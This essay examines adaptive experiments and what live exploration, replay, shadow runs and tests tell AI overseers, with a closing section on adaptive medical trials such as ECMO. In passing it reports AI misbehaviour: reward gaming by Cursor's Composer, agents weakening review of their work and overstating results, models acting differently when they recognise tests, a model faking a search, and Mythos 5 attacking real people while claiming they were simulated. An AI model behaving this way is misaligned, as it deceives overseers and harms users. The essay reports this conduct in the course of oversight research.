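A success counts as 2 if B had a one-in-two chance of being chosen and as 10 if it had a one-in-ten chance. This removes the bias because B is chosen with probability e_t(B) and, when chosen, contributes p/e_t(B) on average. The product is p, whatever B's earlier results were.

The method also works for policies that the system has never followed. An overseer might want to know what would happen if the assistant asked questions only when a user mentions a long-term illness. The analyst keeps the conversations in which the assistant happened to do what this policy requires, and divides each outcome by the recorded probability of the assistant's reply. The analyst can assess many policies from one set of records without trying any of them on users.

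### Zero and tiny probabilities

Weighting fails if the probability is zero. Suppose the assistant never gives the questioning reply to people with kidney disease. Its records would be the same whether that reply would help all of them or harm all of them. An overseer could assume that these people respond like other users, but couldn't test that assumption with the records.

A system can also produce data on B without giving the analyst usable probabilities. *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (Dimakopoulou, Ren and Zhou, 2021) points out that a method based on upper confidence bounds chooses one behaviour with probability one and all the others with probability zero. It may return to B from time to time, but never at random. Thompson's rule chooses at random, and the system can calculate and record the probabilities.

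The weighted estimate is unstable when the system has a very small chance of choosing B. In a million conversations, a single success for B when that chance was one in 100,000 adds 10 percentage points to B's estimated success rate. Even if the chance stays at one in 900, about B's share under a regret-optimal system, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with about 1.1 points for an ordinary average of the same uses of B.

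A doubly robust estimator recovers this lost precision by starting from a guess, m, at B's success rate, and using weighting only to correct the guess. Each conversation contributes

$$m + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{B \text{ used in } t\}}{e_t(B)}\,(Y_t - m).$$

If the probabilities are right and the guess uses only earlier data, the result is unbiased even when the guess is poor. A good guess brings the standard error back to about 1.1 points, but no lower, because the number of uses hasn't changed.

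The limit is more serious for rare harms. Suppose B harms one person in 10,000 and the system always has a one-in-900 chance of using it. If the records contain no harm, the weighted estimate is zero. If they contain one case, the estimate is 9 in 10,000, nine times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many repetitions would equal the true rate, but the overseer has only one set of records and can't learn the rate from it.

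### Confidence intervals after weighting

Even an unbiased estimate can have a misleading confidence interval. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two equally good behaviours, A and B. The system uses them equally often in the first half of the experiment, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever is ahead. B's weighted estimate is much more precise if B is ahead at the halfway point, because the system then uses it more. Over many repetitions, the estimates form a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, but the usual interval assumes a single bell curve.

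Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, show that if the system sets its new odds early in a long experiment and then keeps them fixed, the ordinary average follows the usual bell curve, but the weighted estimate still doesn't. If it changes the odds halfway through, neither estimate follows that curve.

Hadad and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to conversations in which B was very unlikely. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each conversation's doubly robust contribution by √e_t(B), adds up the results and divides by the sum of these square roots. If B was used when it had a one-in-10,000 chance, the correction is then weighted by 100 before this division, instead of 10,000. This introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples, and makes the usual confidence intervals approximately valid.

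The method requires known probabilities and an end date fixed in advance. The probability of using B may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/t. A regret-optimal system fails this condition because its use of a worse behaviour falls about as fast as 1/t. In simulations that met the condition, the intervals had roughly the right coverage even when the worst behaviour had only about 50 observations. The ordinary average was often closer to the truth, especially when the gaps were large, so the main advantage of the adaptive weights was a more reliable interval.

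Researchers have checked the accuracy of such estimates and intervals less often than they have checked hypothesis tests. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference), 8 of 35 measured bias, and 5 of 12 measured how often intervals contained the true value.

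### When users or outcomes change

The calculations so far mostly assume that success rates stay the same. Suppose instead that A and B are always equally good, but both improve from 60% to 80% as users learn to phrase their requests. The system splits the first 1,000 conversations evenly. A then happens to move slightly ahead, and the system uses it for 90% of the next 1,000:

| Period | Uses of A | A's success rate | Uses of B | B's success rate |
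| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 500 | 60% |
| Next 1,000 | 900 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| Both | 1,400 | 73% | 600 | 63% |

B looks about 10 points worse overall, but only because more of its conversations came from the early period. Weighting by the recorded probabilities gives both behaviours 70%, their true average over the two periods. This works because B was still in use in the second period. If the system had dropped B completely, the only data on B would be the early 60%, and an overseer would have to assume that B would have improved as much as A did.

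Medical trials have the same problem. Patients who join late may differ from those who joined early. BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009, enrolled more smokers towards the end. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials in which the treatments were equally good but success rates changed over time. A standard test should wrongly find a difference in about 5% of such trials.

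In one set of simulations, 100 patients joined a trial in groups of ten, and the success rate started at 30% and rose by between 0 and 24 points during the trial. With equal randomisation, the false-positive rate stayed near 5%. With a variant of Thompson's rule, it was about 9% when the success rate didn't rise and almost 15% when it rose the most. With a rule that looks ahead to maximise successes during the trial, the false-positive rate went from 5% to almost 25%. With a rule designed to limit failures while preserving statistical power, it stayed just above 5%.

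Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend has to be large to do serious damage, such as a rise from 30% to 38%. This is less reassuring for an AI system with far more users, because more data shrink the random error but not the error from drift. Suppose the system in the table had a million conversations, and success rates rose from 80% to 81%. The false gap would be about half a point, which is more than five times its standard error.

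A randomisation test is one way to deal with drift. The analyst assumes that every user would have had the same outcome under either behaviour. A computer keeps the outcomes in their original order and reruns the system's assignment rule many times, recording the difference between A and B each time. If few reruns produce a difference as large as the real one, the analyst concludes that the behaviours differ. Every rerun contains the same drift, so drift alone can't make the real result look unusual.

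The test works for any trend, and nobody has to describe the trend first. But it needs a rule that assigns behaviours by chance, and it can miss real differences. Villar and colleagues found that the test kept false positives just below 5% for the look-ahead rule. In a separate simulation with no trend and true success rates of 30% and 70%, the test lowered the chance of detecting the difference from about 81% to 61%. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) develops a more general randomisation-based method for adaptive experiments.

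Another response is to include the date, or the user characteristics that are changing, in a statistical model. In Villar and colleagues' simulations, this controlled false positives when the model had the right form and the relevant characteristics were recorded. However, drift is harder to detect when the system favours one behaviour. In one comparison, the model detected a real trend in 40% of trials with equal randomisation but only 18% with the look-ahead rule. The standard fitting method can also fail if the system drops a behaviour after a few failures and no successes, although a known correction helps.

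### Batches and continuous monitoring

A simpler way to handle drift is to change the odds only between batches of users. Each batch is then an ordinary randomised experiment with fixed odds. The analyst compares A and B within each batch and combines the results. In the table above, this gives a difference of zero in both periods. Robertson and colleagues report that such an analysis can remove the extra false positives caused by time trends but may need a larger sample. Each batch must also contain enough uses of both behaviours, since a batch without B adds nothing to the comparison. An analyst could use only the last batch, but this discards the earlier data, and *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) explores how to improve on this approach.

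Overseers may also want to check results every day and act as soon as something looks wrong. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single planned check, and repeated checks make it more likely that at least one interval will miss the true value. Anytime-valid intervals have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at all checks together, however many there are. If a behaviour's success rate is constant, these intervals work with any rule for choosing behaviours, even one with no randomness. Hadad and colleagues found that they were often wide.

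Comparing two behaviours while users change is harder. Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that earlier methods required each behaviour's probability to stay above a fixed minimum. Their design allows the probabilities to fall towards zero. In round t, the system has probability δ_t of choosing between the two behaviours by a fair coin flip, and otherwise follows its usual algorithm. As long as δ_t shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/4), the intervals are valid in large samples and eventually narrow to the average difference between the behaviours.

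Unlike weighting, randomisation tests and batch-wise comparison, this design adds observations of B as well as making the analysis valid. With δ_t = t^(−0.24), the coin alone would assign B to about 24,000 of a million users, compared with 1,129 under the regret-optimal system. At success rates of 90% for A and 85% for B, giving those 24,000 users B instead of A would mean about 1,200 fewer successes.

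## What live exploration can tell overseers that other evidence cannot

Trying a worse behaviour on more users is justified only if an overseer might act differently as a result, so the value of an observation depends on the decisions it could change. An overseer might replace the current behaviour with an alternative, as OpenAI did when it brought back an older version of GPT-4o. An overseer might also permanently withdraw a dangerous alternative so that nobody falls back on it later, correct the reward measure, or restore a dropped behaviour that has since become better than the current one.

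These decisions require different data. An overseer would need to know how often the questioning reply in the medicine example causes harm before withdrawing it, and how often each reply causes harm before replacing the direct one. Correcting the reward measure requires both ratings and real outcomes for low-rated as well as high-rated behaviours, because an overseer can't tell from records of well-liked replies alone whether the disliked ones do people more good. The overseer would also need recent data to notice a reversal.

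### The value of information

Decision theorists measure evidentiary value by comparing the best decision available now with the best decision after seeing the evidence:

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Here a is a decision, U(a) is how well it turns out, and x is the result of a study. The first term is the value of the overseer's best decision after each possible result, averaged by how likely each result is. The second term is the value of the best decision without the study.

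Suppose an overseer has to choose between the two replies for the next million requests and cares only about serious harm. The overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the questioning reply is safer, in which case switching to it would spare 20 people, and a 70% chance that it is more dangerous, in which case switching would harm 10 more. These numbers are invented too. On average, switching would harm one extra person (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1), so the overseer keeps the direct reply.

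Now suppose a study would correctly identify the safer reply 80% of the time, whichever it is. If the overseer switches only when the study favours the questioning reply, the expected benefit is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 20 \;-\; 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 3.4.$$

The study's result would spare an expected 3.4 people from harm, so the study makes sense only if it harms fewer people than that. If it were right 60% of the time, the expected number spared would fall to 0.8. At 52% it would be zero, because even a result in favour of the questioning reply would not justify switching. A study that records only thumbs-up and thumbs-down may be no better than chance at detecting harm, however many users take part.

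A perfect study would be worth 6. If the overseer already has a study that is right 80% of the time and exposed no users to the worse behaviours, live exploration can add at most 2.6 more. The argument's third premise, that no cheaper source supplies the data, therefore depends on how good the substitutes are.

### Tests, red-teaming and simulated users

Before release, a developer can test any behaviour thousands of times, including one that a live system has dropped, and in situations too dangerous to try on the public. For example, OpenAI tests its models' answers to questions about suicide and health. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or likely to cause failures. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts could have almost any failure rate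 in ordinary use.

In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can find failures that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't tell how often ordinary users would run into them. Experts can also judge aspects of quality that a score doesn't measure. In the medicine example, a pharmacist could say whether the assistant asks the right questions, but not how many people would lose patience and take both medicines anyway.

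A simulated user, usually another language model, can at least respond to the questions, and it can try both replies in as many conversations as a developer can afford. But its patience depends on the simulator. If it gives up less often than real people do, the questioning reply will look safer than it is, and running more simulated conversations will only make the wrong answer more precise. A developer needs some data on real users to check whether the simulator is right.

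### Replaying logged conversations

A more realistic substitute is to replay real conversations. The developer takes a logged conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a different model write the next reply, which no user sees. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. They used replays to estimate how often a new model would misbehave, for instance by deceiving users about its use of tools, and compared the estimates with what happened after release.

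Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the results. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. However, replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot.

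Besides testing new models this way, a developer could replay the same conversations with a behaviour the system has dropped. In the earlier example, a regret-optimal system used B only 1,129 times in a million conversations, but a replay could produce 100,000 of B's replies without showing any to users. If the harm is visible in the text, such as a wrong dose, replay removes much of the case for live exploration.

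The estimates can still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main one. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

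Deploying GPT-5.4 revealed the error in the predicted rate. Overseers can't check predictions this way for a behaviour the system has dropped, although old logs may help if the software around it hasn't changed. Fairly little live use would reveal an error this large. In 10,000 live replies, the chance of seeing at least two cases would be 87% at the actual rate and only about 1% at the predicted rate. With 1,129 replies, the most likely result would be no cases. So live exploration may be more useful for checking replays than for estimating rates from scratch.

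A replay also stops before the user responds. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they were predicting how often the model misbehaves and graded only its final reply. In the medicine example, a replay would show the assistant's questions but not what the person did next. It would also miss effects that build up over weeks, such as a user's growing reliance on a flattering assistant, because a different model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

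Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside auditors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that much error can show roughly which failures are common, but can't measure a small difference between two behaviours.

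### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the system answers live requests with both its current behaviour and a second one, but users see only the current behaviour's answers. Unlike a replay of old logs, a shadow run reflects changes in what people ask. If more people with kidney disease started using the medicine assistant, an overseer could see at once how the questioning reply handled their requests. But a shadow run would not show whether users had become more willing to answer questions, because they would never see the questions.

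Shadow runs are harder for agents, which edit files, send messages and take other actions in the world. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues addressed this problem in replays of coding work by OpenAI employees. They had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. They asked another model to pick out the real run from each pair of real and imitated runs. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

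A deployed assistant usually gets one attempt at a task and one piece of feedback before the user moves on, so a better approach may go untried. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explores by making further, hidden attempts in saved copies of the user's workspace. The model scores these attempts itself, using the feedback on the live attempt as a guide. This improved two small models more than the other methods tested.

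But the feedback in these experiments came from an AI agent with a marking scheme, so the results don't show how well a model can predict a real person's reaction to work that person never saw. Tan and colleagues also show that extra attempts help only when the gain from more options outweighs the errors in the model's scores. For an overseer, those errors could be largest for the behaviours that differ most from the live one, because feedback on the live behaviour is least informative about those.

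### Records of ordinary use

Overseers can also read the records a system produces in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to grade 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. In the public data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and in 1.8% an agent seriously overstated what it had achieved. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

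These figures are useful for deciding whether there is a problem, but much less useful for choosing between models. Each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions, and Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable. A model could look worse because its users gave it harder tasks. Randomly assigning sessions to models would have made the comparison fair. Ordinary records also contain no recent evidence about a behaviour that the system has dropped.

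The table compares the sources for the medicine example. The last row assumes that the developer follows up with users to find out whether they came to harm.

| Source of evidence | What it could show about the questioning reply | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release tests | Errors in selected difficult cases | How often they occur in ordinary use |
| Red-teaming | Failures that experts can provoke | How often users would meet them |
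| Simulated users | Possible reactions to the questions | Whether real people react that way |
| Replay | How often its text contains errors | What users do after reading it |
| Shadow runs | Its replies to current requests | What users would do after reading them |
| Ordinary records | Past reactions and reported harm | Current reactions, once the reply is out of use |
| Randomised live use | Current reactions and harm compared with the direct reply | Harms too rare to appear in the sample |

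### Models that recognise tests

This comparison has assumed that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But models can often recognise a test, and that may change how they behave.

Anthropic looked for this effect in an audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that examined the model's internal states as well as its words. It found that treating the situation as a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Overseers would need to know both to correct the test results.

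The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose to them substantially raised their success rates when the description was correct and substantially lowered them when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

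*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was placed in a test environment designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher, peralice, calls the work very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark was for, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

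Tests can err in either direction, so overseers can't apply the same correction to all of them. They have to measure the gap between tests and real use for each model, which takes data from both. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. When a behaviour is no longer in use, overseers have no current live data to compare with the test results, and a little exploration would supply them.

Replays avoid much of the problem without involving users. Williams and colleagues measured signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replays and traditional tests. Some of the traditional tests were alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends:

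| Sign of test recognition | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

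Because models recognise tests, overseers have a good reason to base evidence on real conversations, but a weaker reason to give users a worse behaviour. Test recognition supports live exploration mainly where a realistic replay is impossible, as it may be when an agent's actions depend on other people's responses. It matters little for a system that chooses between fixed styles of reply and can't tell a test from real use.

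Overseers commonly use one model to read another's actions and written reasoning. This is getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. This problem affects live data too, because if a model's reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing, an overseer could have thousands of extra live conversations and still miss the misbehaviour in them.

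Bad test results remain informative even when a model thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

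If a rejected behaviour does something seriously harmful in a test, an overseer may reasonably withdraw it without trying it on anyone, even though the test may exaggerate how often the harm would occur. If it does well, the overseer has weaker grounds for making it the main behaviour, so live data are more useful.

### Cursor's live training

Companies can learn from live use of their models, as Cursor does with its coding assistant, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates Composer every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model, runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and releases it.

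In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training increased the rate at which the assistant's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. No test with simulated users could have established the first two results with the same confidence. But the three measures don't directly cover harms such as security flaws, which could remain in edits that users were happy to keep.

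Live training also led Composer to exploit its reward in two ways. One involved the tool calls it needs to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. These failures happened in live use but were missing from the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

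In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

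Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits harder to get away with, because real users notice when an assistant isn't helping, and each exploit serves as a bug report. This works when users dislike the result or the company is tracking the right metric, but it fails when users like something that harms them.

The two discoveries support live monitoring more than exploration. Training favoured both exploits, so Cursor could find them without deliberately using behaviours it rated lower. Exploration would instead have helped Cursor decide how often Composer should ask before editing. If Composer had almost stopped editing when requests were unclear, Cursor would have had little new evidence of how users reacted to such edits. Choosing randomly between asking and editing in some of those cases would have provided that evidence.

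Cursor has deliberately used randomness in another product, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that their training method lets the model act randomly, then reinforces whatever earned more reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

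$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Overseers get no data on how programmers respond to suggestions that Tab has stopped showing. For example, programmers might often reject warnings about security flaws, and the model would then learn to withhold them. Nobody would see how programmers responded to such warnings later. The training method gives Cursor no reason to fill this gap. The method needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh data from it.

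*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar cycle, in which each improved model gathers the experience for the next round of training. In tests on simple text games, the cycle raised success rates from round to round. Both designs are sensible ways to improve a product, but they give a developer no reason to keep an older or lower-rated version in use to find out how it behaves.

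### What OpenAI's A/B test did not measure

When OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it was already comparing two versions on live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. Testing ten times as many users would have made these measurements about three times as precise. The larger test would have given stronger evidence that people liked the new version, but that was the wrong basis for deciding whether to release it.

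The other checks had the same gap. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The staff who tried the model by hand had no specific instruction to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Several changes in the update had also looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI later suspected that together they had caused the problem.

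More exploration would have helped little without a measure of sycophancy. With such a measure, OpenAI could have graded the conversations from its existing A/B test, or replayed old conversations with the new model before any user saw it. The text of a conversation usually shows flattery but not its effects on people. To learn whether flattery led more people to act impulsively, OpenAI would have needed to follow up with users of both versions.

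Live use exposed the problem, but only after OpenAI had given the update to all its users. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That evening, before withdrawing the update, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The company concluded that real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss.

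In a 2026 case, OpenAI paused its internal use of a new model on long tasks after a series of incidents. It built difficult tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. After a failure has appeared in live use, a developer can test for it repeatedly without exposing anyone to it. An overseer might therefore need live exploration mainly to discover how a behaviour fails and to check that the tests still match real use, which takes far fewer users than relying on live data for every estimate.

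## What adaptive medical trials showed about patients and evidence

Some medical trials assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, much as a learning AI system shifts its users towards the behaviour that is doing better. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found 65 trials that planned to do this, the earliest from 1985. Many of these trials recorded deaths and recoveries, so they offer evidence on how much this helps patients and how much it weakens the comparison between treatments.

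### The urn and the ECMO trial

The 1985 trial involved newborn babies whose lungs were failing. Doctors normally treated them with a ventilator and drugs. A newer treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), pumps the baby's blood through an artificial lung outside the body, giving the baby's own lungs time to recover. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) explains that the researchers had already used ECMO on dying infants with good results. They felt they had to run a randomised trial, but they didn't want to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies.

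They chose the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the statistician draws a ball at random, assigns the treatment that ball stands for, and puts the ball back. If the baby survives, the statistician adds another ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, the statistician adds one for the other treatment. The trial would stop randomising once ten balls of one kind had gone into the urn.

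The first baby drew ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second drew conventional treatment, a one-in-three chance, and died. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived, which ended the randomised stage. Two more babies then received ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died.

Such a lopsided split was quite likely from the start. Suppose every baby on ECMO survives and every baby on conventional treatment dies. Each outcome then adds an ECMO ball, so baby number i has a 1/(i + 1) chance of conventional treatment. The expected number of conventional babies among the first ten is

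$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1{11} \approx 2.0,$$

and there is a 36% chance of one or none. Bartlett and colleagues later thought it would have been better to start with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the chance of one or none falls to 13%.

If the trial had continued on these assumptions, the number of babies on conventional treatment would have grown only as fast as the logarithm of the total, with about 13 in the first million. A regret-optimal system uses a worse behaviour at a similarly slow rate. But the urn does this only when one treatment never fails. In general, if the better treatment succeeds at rate p₁ and the worse one at rate p₀, the better treatment's share x settles where the share of new balls it gains equals the share it already has:

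$$x = x\,p_1 + (1-x)(1-p_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1-p_0}{(1-p_0)+(1-p_1)}.$$

For the assistant with success rates of 90% for A and 85% for B, the urn would settle at assigning 60% of conversations to A. The other 40% would continue to go to B permanently, far more than under Thompson's rule.

### Why the first trial convinced so few people

One death is weak evidence of how many babies conventional treatment could save. Even if 95% of babies survived on it, a single baby would have a 5% chance of dying. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, adds that the one baby on conventional treatment was the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional care.

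The case for ECMO therefore rested on older records. Bartlett and colleagues said that before their hospital began using ECMO, more than 90% of babies who met their entry criteria had died. They also counted eight babies treated with ECMO after the trial, who all survived. That made 19 survivors in a row, so they could say with 99% confidence that ECMO saved at least 78.5% of such babies. In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that this evidence was ample and that randomising babies to conventional care had become unethical.

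Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston thought the evidence too thin for routine use of ECMO, and began a second trial in 1986. In their own hospitals' records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died on conventional treatment. They randomised babies in balanced blocks of four until either group had four deaths, then gave everyone the other treatment. The results were:

| Stage | Conventional treatment | ECMO |
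| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised | 6 of 10 survived | 9 of 9 survived |
| After the fourth death | not used | 19 of 20 survived |

The difference in the randomised stage fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ware also did a Bayesian calculation that began with no preference for either treatment and ignored the old records. It gave a 1% probability that ECMO was worse.

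Of the ten babies randomised to conventional treatment, 60% survived, compared with 15% in the hospitals' own records. Ware acknowledges that the records were a biased guide, because his team had searched them for groups of patients with high mortality. Without those ten babies, the team would have had no current figure to compare with the 15%. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that overseers could be misled if they compare a live behaviour with old records of one the system has dropped.

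Doctors in the United States adopted ECMO for newborns quickly, but doctors in Britain remained doubtful. *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016) says that the poor quality of the two American trials held back wider use of ECMO. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) tested whether a policy of referring babies for ECMO improved survival to the age of one without severe disability. Between 1993 and 1995, the trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals and split them about evenly between ECMO referral and conventional care. Survival was 68% with ECMO and 41% with conventional care, according to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*. The investigators stopped the trial early because ECMO had a clear advantage. A follow-up paper, also titled *UK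 collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2001), found that the results still favoured ECMO when the children were four.

The 1985 trial identified the better treatment but greatly overstated its advantage. An even split of its first ten babies would have put about five on conventional care, so the urn spared only about four babies the worse treatment. The two later trials gave conventional care to about 100 babies. If the 92 or so in Britain had survived at the ECMO rate, about 25 more would have lived. A more balanced trial in 1985 might not have prevented all of this, because British doctors also worried about long-term disability and cost. Still, the urn's benefit to the babies in one small trial was minor compared with what was at stake for later babies.

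### The dispute over statistical power

The ECMO trial put researchers off response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) for nearly two decades, and they still argue about it. Robertson and colleagues review the main ethical and statistical criticisms. Korn and Freidlin (2011) and Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) simulated trials and found that RAR had less power than equal randomisation, so it needed more patients to detect the same difference. Thall and colleagues also found that it could assign many more patients to the worse treatment. Proschan and Evans (2020) concluded that its problems outweigh any benefit.

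Power falls because a comparison is only as precise as its smaller group allows. With N₁ patients on the better treatment and N₀ on the worse one, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N_0}.$$

In a trial of 200 patients comparing treatments with success rates of 35% and 25%, an even split estimates the difference with a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Putting 180 patients on the better treatment and 20 on the worse raises the standard error to 10.3 points. Matching the even split's precision at that 9-to-1 ratio would take about 513 patients. Response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) also makes the size of each group depend on chance, which lowers power further.

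Robertson and colleagues simulated several rules using the same success rates, with 10,000 trials for each rule. They called an imbalance large if the worse treatment received more patients than the better one by over 10% of the trial's total, which means more than 20 patients in a trial of 200. For comparison, they calculated the result for an imaginary doctor who already knows which treatment is better.

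| Rule | Expected successes in 200 patients | Chance of a large imbalance the wrong way | Expected successes in 654 patients | Chance of a large imbalance the wrong way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip for each patient | 60 | 7% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Play-the-winner urn | 61 | 1% | 199 | under 0.1% |
| Thall and Wathen's rule, τ = ½ | 64 | 8.5% | 215 | 1% |
| Thompson's rule | 65 | 14% | 220 | 4% |
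| Perfect knowledge | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

Thompson's rule achieved half of the gain that perfect knowledge would have brought in the smaller trial, and almost three quarters in the larger one. But results varied widely between simulated trials. In the unluckiest 2.5% of the 200-patient trials, Thompson's rule gave the worse treatment to at least 191 patients.
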